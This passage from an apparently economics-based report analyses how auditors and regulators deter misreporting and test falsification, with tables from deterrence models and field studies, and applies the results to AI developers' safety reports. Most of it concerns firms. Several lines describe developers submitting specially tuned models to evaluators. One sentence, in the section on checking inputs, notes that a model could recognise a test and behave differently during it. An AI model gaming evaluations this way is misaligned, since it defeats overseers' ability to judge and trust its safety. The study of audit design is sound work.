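The developer that moved contractors' access to a system that keeps logs for only a week resembles the user of encryption. Companies delete logs for ordinary reasons, so a ban would also block legitimate deletion, but an auditor who discovered the false security statement could see what the deletion had hidden. The penalty could then be higher, though Sanchirico's objection that firms would also try to hide the concealment applies here.

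Some concealment also reduces harm. A company that moves toxic waste illegally is harder to catch if it uses sealed containers, but those containers also prevent leaks. To address this, Stanley suggests an additional penalty for any harm the waste causes.

### Keeping firms from doing something worse

If a firm faces the largest possible penalty for a minor misreport, it has no reason to stop at a minor one. George Stigler argued in 1970 that worse offenses should therefore carry larger penalties, a principle known as marginal deterrence. Stanley regards Malik's argument as an instance of this principle in which the concealment is the additional harm.

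Suppose the developer has only 50 to lose, so the authority cannot impose the penalty of 100 that would deter a prepared test. At the audit rates used above, the test is worth 5 to the developer. An omission is worth 8 before penalties, and each unit of penalty reduces that value by 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4). With a penalty of 40, an omission earns nothing, so the developer prepares the test. To make the developer prefer the omission, the authority must lower the penalty for omissions below 15.

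The reduction also leads firms that would otherwise have been honest to omit incidents. Suppose only 30 of 100 such developers have the skill to prepare a test. If the penalty for omissions is slightly above 40, those 30 prepare their tests and the other 70 report honestly. If it is slightly below 15, all 100 omit incidents. The lower penalty is worthwhile only if a prepared test does more than about three times as much harm as an omission.

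Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, work out the best penalties when people can choose how harmful an act to commit. The authority monitors all acts at the same rate but can prosecute and punish them at different rates. They find that some very minor acts should be legal, and that for less harmful acts, a slight increase in harm should raise the expected penalty by less than the additional harm. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may have to rise by more or less than the harm, depending on how monitoring costs compare with the costs of prosecution and punishment.

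The case for graded penalties is weaker if the authority can direct its audits at particular acts. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm if the chance of being caught is the same for every act. If enforcement can target each act separately, the best penalties are equal. An auditor with separate checks for figures, omissions and prepared tests can steer firms by varying its audit rates, like the benefits agency discussed earlier, and keep the same high penalty for everything. An auditor that makes general inspections has to rely more on differences between penalties.

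Some evidence suggests that offenders respond to differences in penalties. Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, combined data on the sentences of US inmates with measures of maximum punishments and monitoring costs across states over 50 years. Where penalties rose more steeply with the severity of the crime, crimes tended to be less severe. This is a correlation among people in prison, and firms that file reports may respond differently.

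### Untrue statements and misleading ones

Whether a statement misleads people depends on what they expect as well as on whether it is true. If every seller exaggerates by a tenth and buyers subtract a tenth, the exaggeration misleads no one, but a seller who gives the exact figure leaves buyers with too low an estimate. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) ask whether penalties should be for saying something untrue or for creating a false belief. US securities law uses both approaches. The regulator can penalise a company for a material misstatement without evidence that investors relied on it, while damages at trial typically depend on the loss the misstatement caused.

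In this model, a sender wants readers to think well of something, such as the safety of an AI system, whose true level is θ. The sender has an imperfect private estimate, s, but the official way of reporting adds noise, x, so the literally true report is s + x. For example, a prescribed test might happen to contain many easy questions. The developer knows that the official score of 97 per cent overstates its system's safety, but the rules require it to report that score.

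The sender chooses a report r, and readers form a belief P(r) about θ. The sender's payoff is

P(r) − (c/2)(r − s − x)² − (e/2)(P(r) − E(θ|s))².

The first term is the benefit of being thought safe. The second is the lying penalty, which grows with the distance between the report and the literally true one. The third is the deception penalty, which grows with the distance between what readers believe and the sender's own belief, E(θ|s). The parameters c and e set the strength of the two penalties (c is not an audit cost here).

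Bertomeu and Cheynel find that a higher lying penalty reduces the average exaggeration but makes reports less informative, because it pushes the sender towards the literally true report, including what the sender knows to be noise. With a higher deception penalty, the sender removes more of the noise, so readers learn more and respond more strongly to the report. Each unit of exaggeration is then worth more to the sender, so it exaggerates more on average.

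Readers' sensitivity, β, is the amount by which their belief rises when the report rises by one unit. It is the positive solution of

eβ² + (cΔ − eλ)β − c = 0.

Here λ is the sensitivity that readers would have if they could see s directly, and 1/Δ is their sensitivity to literally true reports. The solution always lies between the two. With λ = 0.8 and Δ = 1.5, and assuming that the official noise averages zero, the paper's formulas give:

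| Lying penalty c | Deception penalty e | Sensitivity β | Average exaggeration | Weight on the noise x in the report | Uncertainty left after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 26% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 31% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 21% |

Quadrupling the lying penalty removes three-quarters of the exaggeration but leaves readers knowing less. Quadrupling the deception penalty brings their uncertainty close to 20 per cent, which is the lowest it can go because the sender's own estimate is imperfect.

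Readers in this model expect the average exaggeration and subtract it, so it does not mislead them, but it still costs the sender money. As the lying penalty approaches zero, reports become fully informative, but the exaggeration and the sender's expected costs grow without limit. When the penalty is exactly zero, reports carry no information and readers ignore them.

Among policies that make reports almost fully informative, the one that costs the sender least combines a very high deception penalty with a moderate lying penalty. Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider adding a penalty for reports that are both untrue and misleading. In theory, this can make reports almost fully informative while bringing the sender's expected costs close to zero, because the authority can then be lenient toward untrue reports that mislead nobody.

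These results cover only equilibria in which reports and beliefs follow straight-line rules, and Bertomeu and Cheynel leave open whether other kinds of equilibrium do better. The model also has no audits, so the sender pays both penalties automatically, as though somebody always knew s and x. A real auditor can compare a report with the official test result, but to prove deception it has to establish what the developer privately believed and what readers concluded. If this makes the detection rate lower for deception, the authority needs a larger fine to produce the same e. This matters for laws that prohibit both false and misleading statements, including those for AI developers.

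### Omissions that look like mistakes

Many penalties also depend on whether the firm meant to mislead. Raskolnikov notes that economists have struggled to explain why so many legal rules depend on a person's state of mind. Penalties based on intent are awkward in an audit game because the firm can choose a misreport that looks accidental.

Hamilton and Smith (2021), in *Error or fraud?*, tested whether managers do this and whether it works, in experiments with 58 corporate managers and 215 auditors. The managers chose between ways of committing fraud. In a 2017 version of the study, with the same number of managers but only 108 auditors, managers could leave expenses out of the financial statements or, more actively, record revenue too early. They could also leave critical information about the transaction out of a supporting document, or put misleading information in it.

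The managers preferred omission in both the accounts and the documents. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, they believed that it would make the fraud look less intentional. Auditors did generally think that misstatements involving omissions were unintentional. They were less sceptical of a missing transaction than of one that the firm had recorded wrongly, and less sceptical of a supporting document that lacked information than of one that misrepresented something.

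The auditors were judging misstatements that somebody had already identified. The experiment therefore shows how omission can reduce the penalty F after detection, in addition to any effect it has on the detection rate d. Suppose a deliberate omission costs the developer 50 if the auditor recognises it as deliberate, but only 5 if the auditor takes it for a mistake, which happens 60 per cent of the time. The average penalty is then 23. With a gain of 8 and a detection rate of 0.4, the auditor has to search for omissions in 87 per cent of reports to deter them, compared with 40 per cent if it always recognised intent. (These numbers are invented. The managers in the experiment also faced no real prosecution, which might have changed their choices.)

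A firm can also try to influence the auditor's judgement after the auditor discovers a misstatement. In *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle (2024) distinguish two kinds of explanation that managers give when an auditor asks about a misstatement: excuses, which make it seem unintentional, and justifications, which make it seem appropriate.

An authority could avoid having to judge intent by imposing the full penalty of 50 for every omission it finds. The required audit probability would fall back to 40 per cent, but honest firms would be penalised for their mistakes. A firm that accidentally left an incident out of one report in twenty would expect to lose 0.4 per report. That would give it a reason to keep better records, and possibly also to record fewer incidents.

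## What changes when the firm can manipulate the test itself?

When the hypothetical developer gives testers a specially tuned version of its model, the developer's report matches the test records, so auditing the report more often does not reveal the falsification. The auditor has to check what went into the test, for example by comparing the tested version with the one customers use.

An auditor that cannot do this well may still be able to design a better test.

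### Setting the pass mark above the requirement

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study a regulator that designs a test knowing that firms can secretly falsify its inputs. Their main example is the defeat device, software like Volkswagen's that lowers a car's emissions only during tests. The regulator announces the test and wants to approve only firms that meet a requirement. Every firm wants approval and can pay to look better than it is. The more it exaggerates its quality, the more it pays.

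As an invented example, suppose a firm needs a quality of 60 out of 100. Each point of score costs 1 to fake, and passing is worth 10. If the pass mark is 60, any firm with a quality between 50 and 60 can profit by faking a pass. The regulator should therefore set the pass mark at 70. A firm with a quality of 59 would then have to spend 11 to gain 10, so it gives up. A firm at 65 spends 5 to gain 10, and one at exactly 60 breaks even (assume it goes ahead).

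All the qualified firms now pass and no others do, but the qualified firms between 60 and 70 have to inflate their scores, because the regulator would reject them if they were honest. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification because it corrects a test that would otherwise be too strict.

A higher pass mark does not necessarily lead to more falsification. Suppose there are 100 firms with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100. With a pass mark of 60, ten unqualified firms spend an average of 5 each on faking. If the pass mark rises to 70, ten qualified firms spend that amount instead, so total spending on faking stays at 50.

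### Could the regulator use a test that nobody falsifies?

In many models, including Border and Sobel's, the auditor can find the best rule by considering only rules that make everyone honest. This is part of what economists call the revelation principle. But Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that in their model, where the firm can manipulate the test, the best test has to leave some falsification in place. For example, if the regulator lowers the pass mark from 70 to 60 because a firm at 60 will pass anyway by pretending to be at 70, a firm at 55 can then pass by faking 5 points instead of 15.

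An earlier version of *Test Design under Falsification* also considers the best test that no firm would falsify, and finds that it leaves firms better off. In the example, the probability of passing such a test could rise steadily from zero at a score of 55 to one at 65. Each additional point in that range raises a firm's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That increase is worth 1 to the firm, the same as the cost of faking a point, so the firm gains nothing by faking.

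Out of 100 firms, slightly more than one unqualified firm would pass on average, and the same number of qualified firms would fail. In return, firms would save the 50 they spend on faking under the pass mark of 70. A regulator that cares only about approving the right firms would still choose 70.

### When faking is cheap compared with passing

Raising the pass mark deters faking only if the scale goes high enough. Suppose passing is worth 50 instead of 10. Even a pass mark of 100 would not deter a firm with a quality of 59, which would pay 41 to gain 50. All firms with a quality above 50 would fake a perfect score.

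The best test then also gives some unqualified firms a chance of passing with their true scores. If passing is worth 50, for example, an honest firm at 55 passes 10 per cent of the time. Its expected gain is 5, the same as if it paid 45 to fake a perfect score. If passing is worth 160, the regulator must also reject half of the firms with perfect scores, because otherwise even firms of very low quality would gain by faking.

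Perez-Richet and Skreta's formulas give the following results for 100 firms, assuming that the benefit or harm from approving a firm is proportional to its distance from 60:

| Value of passing | Score with the best chance of passing | Chance of passing with that score | Qualified firms that pass (out of 40) | Unqualified firms that pass (out of 60) | Total spent on faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
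| 10 | 70 | 100% | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 100% | 40 | 1 | 800 |
| 160 | 100 | 50% | 20 | 5 | 800 |

If faking costs nothing, no test of this kind can tell the regulator anything.

### When the regulator can see the falsification

A regulator can do better if it learns how a firm has falsified a test. If it can also commit to rejecting any firm that falsifies, it can approve exactly the right firms. Without that commitment, it might discover some falsification and still prefer to approve the firm. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that in this case it can deter falsification by using more than two grades.

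For example, suppose a firm submits 36 products, 9 of them safe, and the regulator approves any group in which at least half the products are safe. Faking is free. With a pass-or-fail test, the firm passes off 9 unsafe products as safe, and the regulator approves 18 products, half of them unsafe. The regulator could instead use a test that gives honest submissions these grades on average:

| Grade | Safe products | Unsafe products |
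|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 |
| Low | 0 | 24 |

The regulator approves the top two grades, which contain 12 products, 3 of them unsafe. If the firm passes off even one unsafe product as safe, more than half of the middle grade will be unsafe, and the regulator will reject that whole grade. The best the firm can then do is pass off 9 unsafe products as safe, which puts 6 of them in the high grade. The regulator would approve 12 products, the same number as if the firm had been honest, so the firm gains nothing by falsifying.

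This example assumes the regulator sees exactly how much the firm falsified. Perez-Richet and Skreta expect the method would still help if detection were imperfect, but they do not model that case.

### Testing for two things

Approval often depends on more than one test, and preparing for one can make it harder to pass another. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, give the example of a bank that must meet both liquidity and leverage requirements. If the regulator tests liquidity first, the bank can buy liquid assets for that test and get rid of them before the leverage test. It cannot do this if the regulator runs both tests at once.

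Suppose passing both tests is worth 10 to the bank, and meeting both requirements at once would cost it 12. Meeting one requirement costs 4, and switching to the other costs another 5 (these figures are invented). If the bank knows the order of the tests, it can pass both for 9. If the tests take place together, it gives up. It also gives up if the regulator secretly picks the order at random, because the bank would prepare for the wrong test half the time. Even if it stopped after a wrong guess, it would spend 6.5 on average for an expected gain of 5.

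Qiu and Shan find that if firms can only manipulate how they appear, the regulator should use a fixed order of tests that firms know, rather than joint tests or a secret order, and make the tests stricter than the true requirements. Whatever the order, the tests have to be strict to keep out unqualified firms, so they would also exclude some qualified ones. A known order makes it easier for those qualified firms to pass.

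If firms respond to tests by actually improving, the regulator should set the tests at the true requirements and give them together. Every firm that passes is then qualified. If the tests came in a fixed order, a firm could improve its liquidity for the first test and undo the improvement for the second. Giving the tests in a secret random order works as well as giving them together, unless the two requirements conflict sharply. In Qiu and Shan's geometric model, each requirement is a straight line, and the random order works as well if the lines meet at an angle of at least 30 degrees.

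An AI developer might face a similar pair of tests, one for whether its model refuses dangerous requests and another for whether it still answers harmless ones. If the tests are a week apart, the developer could submit a cautious version for the first and a more permissive one for the second. If the developer is willing to train one model that passes both tests, the regulator should run them on the same version.

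In Qiu and Shan's model, the regulator's first priority is keeping out unqualified firms. If it instead had to accept every qualified firm, the best procedure under manipulation would depend on how firms' qualities are distributed.

### How hard to test, and for how long

A regulator can also keep testing a firm until the regulator is ready to decide. Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, model this as a probation period, in which an employer or regulator does not know whether a worker or firm is good or bad. With one kind of test, the regulator looks for proof that the firm is safe and approves it if it passes. With the other, the regulator looks for proof that the firm is unsafe and refuses approval if it fails.

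An unsafe firm can pay to imitate a safe one. While it does, it produces the same evidence as a safe firm, so the tests reveal nothing. More intensive testing makes imitation more attractive, which limits how much the regulator can test. Imitation does not pay as long as

pass rate × gain from passing + failure rate × loss from failing ≤ cost of imitation.

The pass rate is how often the tests would pass a safe firm, and the failure rate is how often they would catch an unsafe one that is not imitating. Suppose approval is worth 10 to an unsafe firm, refusal costs it 10, and imitation costs 4 a month (all invented). The regulator's limits depend on how much the firm's current position is worth to it:

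| Value of the firm's current position | Highest monthly pass rate, with no failure tests | Highest monthly failure rate, with no pass tests |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.22 |

The regulator can look intensively for failures when the firm already expects refusal and for passes when it expects approval, because the firm then has little to lose from a failure or to gain from a pass.

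Cetemen and Dilmé first assume that the regulator cannot commit to future tests. If imitation is expensive and delay does little harm, the regulator looks only for failures when it thinks the firm is probably unsafe, and only for passes when it thinks the firm is probably safe. It tests less intensively as time passes without a result, until its belief about the firm reaches a level at which it looks for both equally. It then continues until it finds one or the other. Every decision that follows testing is therefore correct, but reaching one may take a long time.

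If imitation costs little and delay costs a lot, the regulator decides without testing. Suppose that approving a safe firm is worth 100 to the regulator, approving an unsafe one costs it 100, and the firm is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If imitation costs 4 a month and the regulator uses both tests equally, the limit on each rate is 4/20, or 0.2 a month. The expected gain from approving safe firms is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 a month, so testing is worthwhile only if a month's delay costs less than 10. If imitation cost 2 a month, delay would have to cost less than 5.

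A regulator that can commit keeps the testing rates constant instead of reducing them. One policy that can be best is to look only for passes and keep testing until one appears. In the example, the pass rate would be 0.4 a month, so a safe firm would wait two and a half months on average, while an unsafe one would wait forever. Another is to look for failures as intensively as possible but approve only after a pass. An unsafe firm then expects a quick refusal, while a safe one waits about five months if firms care almost as much about the future as the present.

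Both policies are hard to stick to. Under the first, the regulator keeps testing long after it is almost certain that the firm is unsafe. Under the second, it withholds approval even when it is almost certain that the firm is safe.

Cetemen and Dilmé also find that adding deliberate errors to the tests does not help a regulator that cannot commit, although random approvals helped in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, the regulator can make imitation less attractive by testing less often, without approving any unsafe firms. Their results assume that the test result determines the decision. If the regulator could ignore it, more complicated outcomes would be possible.

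### Results that look counterfeit

A regulator or customer that can vary how much it pays has more options than one that can only approve or refuse. *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals* (Clausen, 2011) studies an employer who wants an agent to work carefully but sees only results that the agent may have replaced with counterfeits. He finds that the best contract pays less for results that look counterfeit and is lenient about bad results that the agent could have hidden.

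In his simplest example, careful work costs the agent 1 and produces result A, B or C with equal probability, while careless work always produces A. The agent can replace A with a fake B for free, but cannot fake C. Clausen's conditions lead to these bonuses, measured by their value to the agent:

| Result | Bonus if the agent cannot fake anything | Bonus if the agent can fake B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
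| B | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 3 |

In both cases, the average bonus for careful work is 1, enough to cover its cost. B is as good a sign of careful work as C, but the agent would fake B if it earned more than A, so the whole bonus has to be paid for C. An agent who dislikes risk must be paid more on average to accept the added risk, so the possibility of faking raises the average payment even if the agent never fakes anything.

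Clausen measures how suspicious a result is by dividing its frequency among counterfeits by its frequency among genuine results. A pattern found in 30 per cent of counterfeits and 10 per cent of genuine results has a ratio of 3. If the ratio is high enough, an apparently good result should earn less than no result at all. Clausen compares this with Google's practice of discarding suspicious clicks on advertisements and blacklisting websites that produce too many. Deterring counterfeits costs more as they become harder to distinguish from genuine results, and if the two are identical, no payment scheme can make the agent work carefully.

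Leniency matters most for bad news that is easy to hide. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites, discovered in July 2011 that somebody had hacked its servers. It tried to cover up the intrusion and declared bankruptcy that September. Clausen blames the industry's incentives for the attempted cover-up. If an AI developer could easily keep an incident off its list, the penalty for reporting it would need to be mild. The same reasoning limited the charge for reporting in Wang and colleagues' model.

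Clausen's optimal contracts can deter all falsification, unlike Perez-Richet and Skreta's test. The employer can pay the agent whatever a counterfeit would have earned, because in this model doing so does not make any new counterfeit worthwhile. In the pass-mark example, by contrast, passing firms at 60 gave firms below 60 an easier target. Clausen's result also requires the employer to know what the agent can counterfeit. Otherwise, even the best contract may leave some fraud in place.

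### Harder tests, less predictable tests and checks on inputs

To choose a pass mark, the regulator has to know how many points a firm would be willing to fake, which is the gain from passing divided by the cost of a point. If it gets either figure wrong, it will approve unqualified firms or reject qualified ones. In the original example, the regulator set the pass mark at 70 because it believed that each point costs 1 to fake:

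| Actual cost of faking a point | Points a firm would fake | Lowest quality that passes | Mistakes per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 10 unqualified firms pass |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | None |
| 2 | 5 | 65 | 5 qualified firms fail |

Underestimating the gain from passing has the same effect as overestimating the cost of faking. If passing is worth 20 instead of 10, firms with a quality of 50 will pass. If the cost of faking differs between firms, no single pass mark will be right for all of them. A high pass mark also fails qualified firms that refuse to fake their scores, such as an honest firm at 65.

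A less predictable test could make faking harder. If keeping the questions secret raises the cost of faking each point from 1 to 2, the regulator can lower the pass mark to 65, and fewer qualified firms will have to inflate their scores. But secret questions may not help against a special version of a model that refuses every dangerous request, whatever the wording. Qiu and Shan's results also suggest caution about keeping the order of tests secret when firms respond only by manipulating the tests, because that secrecy makes it harder for qualified firms to pass strict tests.

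With checks on inputs, the regulator can use the deterrence condition again. Suppose a check detects falsification half the time (d = 0.5) and the penalty is 50, so a falsifying firm that is sure to be checked expects to lose 25. The regulator can then set the pass mark at the true requirement of 60. It needs to check 40 per cent of firms that score exactly 60, but a smaller share of those with higher scores, because higher scores cost an unqualified firm more to fake. At 70, faking costs more than passing is worth, so the regulator doesn't need to check. On average, it makes two checks per 100 firms, and no firm has a reason to falsify.

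A regulator that does not know what faking costs could check 40 per cent of firms that pass. This would take 16 checks per 100 firms, but would deter falsification even if faking were free. The regulator would still need to know the gain from passing and the detection rate. If checks caught only one falsification in ten, even checking every firm would add just 5 to the expected cost of faking. The pass mark would then have to be 65, and qualified firms scoring below it would have to falsify their scores to pass and risk a penalty.

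Comparing the tested version of an AI model with the one customers use would usually detect a swap by the developer, but it would find nothing if a single version recognised the test and behaved differently during it.

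## What did firms and auditors do when audits changed?

Governments sometimes change their audits in ways that let researchers see how firms respond. A tax authority may send letters to only some firms, or a regulator may choose at random which plants get a new kind of auditor. Most studies of these changes concern taxes or pollution. Each tests only part of the theory, such as whether firms switch to kinds of misreporting that auditors check less.

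### Correcting one figure by inflating another

Ecuador's tax authority learned how well offsetting entries work when it began to compare firms' reported revenue with estimates based on other firms' declared purchases and on credit card, customs and bank data. In 2011 and 2012, it emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than these estimates, asking them to correct their past tax returns.

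Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, examined how the firms responded. In the first round, which covered returns for 2008, the authority told firms only that there was a gap. In the later rounds, it also told them how much revenue it had calculated. The last two columns below cover firms that raised their revenue figure:

| Tax year | Did firms learn the amount? | Firms that filed a correction | Share of these that matched the authority's figure exactly | Revenue added per dollar of gap | Costs added per dollar of added revenue |
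|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | No | 19% | 6% | $0.36 | $0.94 |
| 2009 | Yes | 11% | 39% | $0.92 | $1.03 |
| 2010 | Yes | 16% | 35% | $0.93 | $0.99 |

Across the three years, firms added 96 cents of costs for each dollar of revenue they added. Firms that knew how much revenue the authority had found missing raised their taxable profit by less than 4 cents for each dollar of it. Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the notices raised about $2 million in tax. The firms that filed corrections would have owed about $23 million more if they had matched the authority's revenue figure and changed nothing else.

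Some of the added costs may have been real. The authority chose whom to audit partly by profit as a share of revenue, so a firm that hid sales had a reason to hide costs too. But honest bookkeeping errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Of the firms that raised their revenue, 38 per cent had first reported none, and many added almost exactly as much in costs as in revenue. They most often put the added costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could check only through an expensive audit. The managers in Hamilton and Smith's experiment made a similar choice when they preferred omissions that would look accidental.

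The study has no randomly chosen control group. It assumes that firms would not have changed their old returns without a notice, which is plausible because fewer than 1 per cent of other firms did so. The notices concerned completed years, so the changes reflect what firms reported rather than how they ran their businesses.

More than 80 per cent of the firms filed no correction. About 7 per cent of the emailed notices bounced, but most firms simply did not respond. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute firms for not responding only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which it considered too expensive. The authority had already detected these firms' misreports, but the penalty F they faced was close to zero.

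Carrillo and colleagues mention similar evidence from the Philippines, where Dean Yang found in 2008 that when the government cracked down on one method of avoiding customs duty, importers shifted to another.

### Falsified measurements

Volkswagen's emissions software shows that firms falsify tests, but one firm's case cannot show how falsification varies with the type of audit. The closest evidence comes from China, where city governments had reason to make their air look cleaner than it was. In 2016, some provinces gained direct access to the monitoring stations in their cities. Song's *Three Essays on Strategic Misreporting* compares these provinces with others before and after the change.

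Song distinguishes between interfering with a monitoring station, which this report calls falsification, and tampering with the data it produces. The reform reduced interference on both ordinary and heavily polluted days, but does not appear to have reduced tampering. This fits the earlier point that each form of misreport needs its own check. However, Song had to estimate the amount of misreporting because nobody observed it directly, and city governments may not respond to audits as firms do.

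### Learning when the inspector comes

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, in September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries authority to test different ways of enforcing the ban in 2015. Chilean fish vendors work in groups that move between street markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly chose 83 of 106 groups for inspections. An inspector who found illegal hake would confiscate it and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

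The researchers also randomly assigned groups to different inspection schedules. Some groups could expect inspectors at the same times every week, while others faced a changing schedule. Separately, some groups received one visit a week and others two. People posing as shoppers tried to buy hake at the stalls, so the researchers could observe violations that the inspectors missed.

Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by about 18 percentage points compared with markets with no intervention. But some vendors began to hide their hake, or put it on ice and claimed to have bought it before the ban. When hidden and supposedly frozen hake is included, the estimated reduction falls to 13 points and could be due to chance.

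The schedule made a large difference. These estimates cover hake in any form:

| Inspections | Change in share of stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6 | 8 |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19 | 9 |
| Twice a week | −7 | 10 |
| Once a week | −16 | 9 |

The difference between predictable and unpredictable schedules is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Vendors also sold more on the days and in the markets that inspectors did not visit, just as Burnat and Davidson's simulated firm lied only in unaudited rounds. The comparison between visited and unvisited days and markets is weaker evidence, because the authority chose which markets to visit within each group's route.

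More frequent inspections seem to have worked less well, which the basic deterrence condition does not predict. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which each visit makes the vendor expect more visits, so p rises, but also shows the vendor where inspectors look, so d falls. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or passing it off as frozen, and after a fourth visit virtually all of them were.

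The case against frequent inspections is much less certain than the case against predictable ones. The difference between one and two visits a week could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). In the model, frequent inspections also become the better policy again once vendors have learned all the tricks they can.

In other areas, the authority used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers not to buy hake in September. The campaign reduced sales by 13 percentage points, as much as inspections did, and where it ran without inspections, no vendors hid hake or claimed it was frozen. The campaign lowered the gain g by reducing demand, so it gave vendors no new reason to spend money on concealment. Nussim and Tabbach's proposal to make the legal alternative more valuable has the same advantage. The Chilean government later expanded the campaign.

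The experiment lasted only a month, and the shoppers could record whether a stall sold hake but not how much. Every vendor faced the same fine, so the results do not show the effect of a larger fine.

### Publishing the audit rule

An auditor can keep its visits unpredictable and still publish the rule it uses to choose whom to audit. Italy published its rule for small firms and the self-employed. Just before firms filed their tax returns, the revenue agency gave them software that calculated how much revenue a business like theirs should have. A firm that reported at least this amount was exempt from audits under that system, though not from all tax audits.

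This resembles the threshold rule described earlier, except that each firm has its own threshold. The theory predicts that many firms with revenue above their threshold will report exactly the threshold. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022) found a large cluster of firms at their thresholds in more than 26 million files from 2007 to 2016. The clustering was stronger where firms had more opportunity and more reason to evade tax.

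Publishing a threshold can raise or lower tax revenue. Firms just below it learn that they are at risk of an audit and report more, while firms above it learn that they are safe and may report less. Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimate that publishing the thresholds raised average reported revenue by 6.3 to 7.7 per cent. This estimate depends on their model of how firms would have behaved if the thresholds had been secret, since the data contain no such firms.

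A reform that began in 2011 reached different sectors at different times. Under it, firms above the threshold got more protection from audits, and those below it were promised closer attention. Firms on both sides then reported revenue closer to the threshold. On average, reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2 per cent over six years.

Firms in Ecuador offset their extra reported revenue with extra reported costs. Di Gregorio and Paradisi suggest that Italian firms had limited scope to do this because the software calculated each firm's threshold from the firm's own figures, and higher reported costs raised the threshold. An auditor may therefore be able to reduce displacement from one figure to another without checking the second, if a false entry in the second makes the first look less plausible.

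The reform strengthened a threshold that firms already knew, so the rise in profits does not measure the effect of publishing a threshold. Together, the Italian and Chilean studies support publishing an audit rule while keeping visit dates private, although no single study tested both.

### What firms reported after an audit

In the basic model, an audit doesn't change a firm's later reports, because the firm already knows the audit probability, the detection rate and the penalty. Real firms have to guess these values, and an audit gives them new information.

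*How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024) compared audited firms in Finland with similar firms that had not been audited. The tax authority had selected the audited firms because something about them suggested a problem. After the audit, the audited firms' reported profits rose by 12 per cent on average compared with the other firms, and stayed higher for the five years of the study. Most of the increase came from firms where the audit had found errors.

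Reported revenue and labour costs both rose, so some firms had probably been making their whole business look smaller than it was. Carrillo and colleagues found signs of the same strategy in Ecuador. The audits uncovered an average of €24,000 in unpaid tax per firm, and the change in later reports brought in another €9,000 over five years. An authority that counted only what its audits uncovered would miss more than a quarter of the total.

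Audits also made bankruptcy more likely. About 4.6 per cent of the comparison firms went bankrupt, compared with about 6.4 per cent of audited firms, an increase of 39 per cent. The whole increase came from firms that had broken the rules. Finnish surcharges usually range from 10 to 50 per cent, but for a firm that can survive only by underpaying tax, the total loss F from detection can include the business.

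Harju and colleagues did not have the risk scores that the authority used to select firms. They matched audited firms with unaudited ones on other characteristics and showed that the two groups followed similar trends for four years before the audit. The audited firms might still have differed in ways that only the authority could see. The matching also left out the largest firms, which the authority audits so often that they have few unaudited counterparts.

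The type of audit matters too. In the 1990s, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did more than 80 per cent of its audits of individuals in person, but by 2023 it did about 85 per cent by mail. An in-person audit costs the IRS $6,418 on average, compared with $564 for one by mail. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) reports how about 17,000 self-employed people responded to audits of their 2014 returns. It compares them with unaudited taxpayers, weighted to match the audited ones on characteristics that included the IRS's risk scores.

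| Audit | Began before the next year's return | Began after the next year's return |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Reported tax rose 42% ($2,500) | Reported tax rose 21% ($1,600) |
| By mail | Reported tax fell 3% ($71), then 6% ($127) | Reported tax rose 26% ($1,294) |

The figure for early in-person audits is a two-year average. The figures for early mail audits are separate for the first and second years, and those for late audits cover only the first return filed after the audit began.

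A late mail audit raised reported tax by more than twice its cost within a year, while an early one slightly reduced later tax. In-person audits had a more reliable effect, but each cost as much as 11 mail audits. The results were similar for returns from 2010 to 2013.

The decline after early mail audits may have happened because taxpayers learned how little these audits find. In a survey, most people whom the IRS had audited by mail said they had not been audited. Earlier research also found that audits can reduce compliance if they fail to detect a misreport. This finding qualifies a result from *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, where even an audit that finds nothing strengthens deterrence because it shows that the inspector is active. The firm in that model already knows the detection rate. A real firm that gets away with a misreport might raise its estimate of p but lower its estimate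 of d.

However, a low detection rate cannot by itself explain why late mail audits increased reported tax. Beer and colleagues found that differences in the tax issues examined did not explain it either. They suggest that psychological factors may be responsible, but have not tested this.

### Auditors who work for the firm they audit

The auditors discussed so far have been public authorities or people acting in their interest. In many markets, including financial accounting, the audited firm chooses and pays its own auditor. This gives an auditor that wants more work a reason to overlook misreports.

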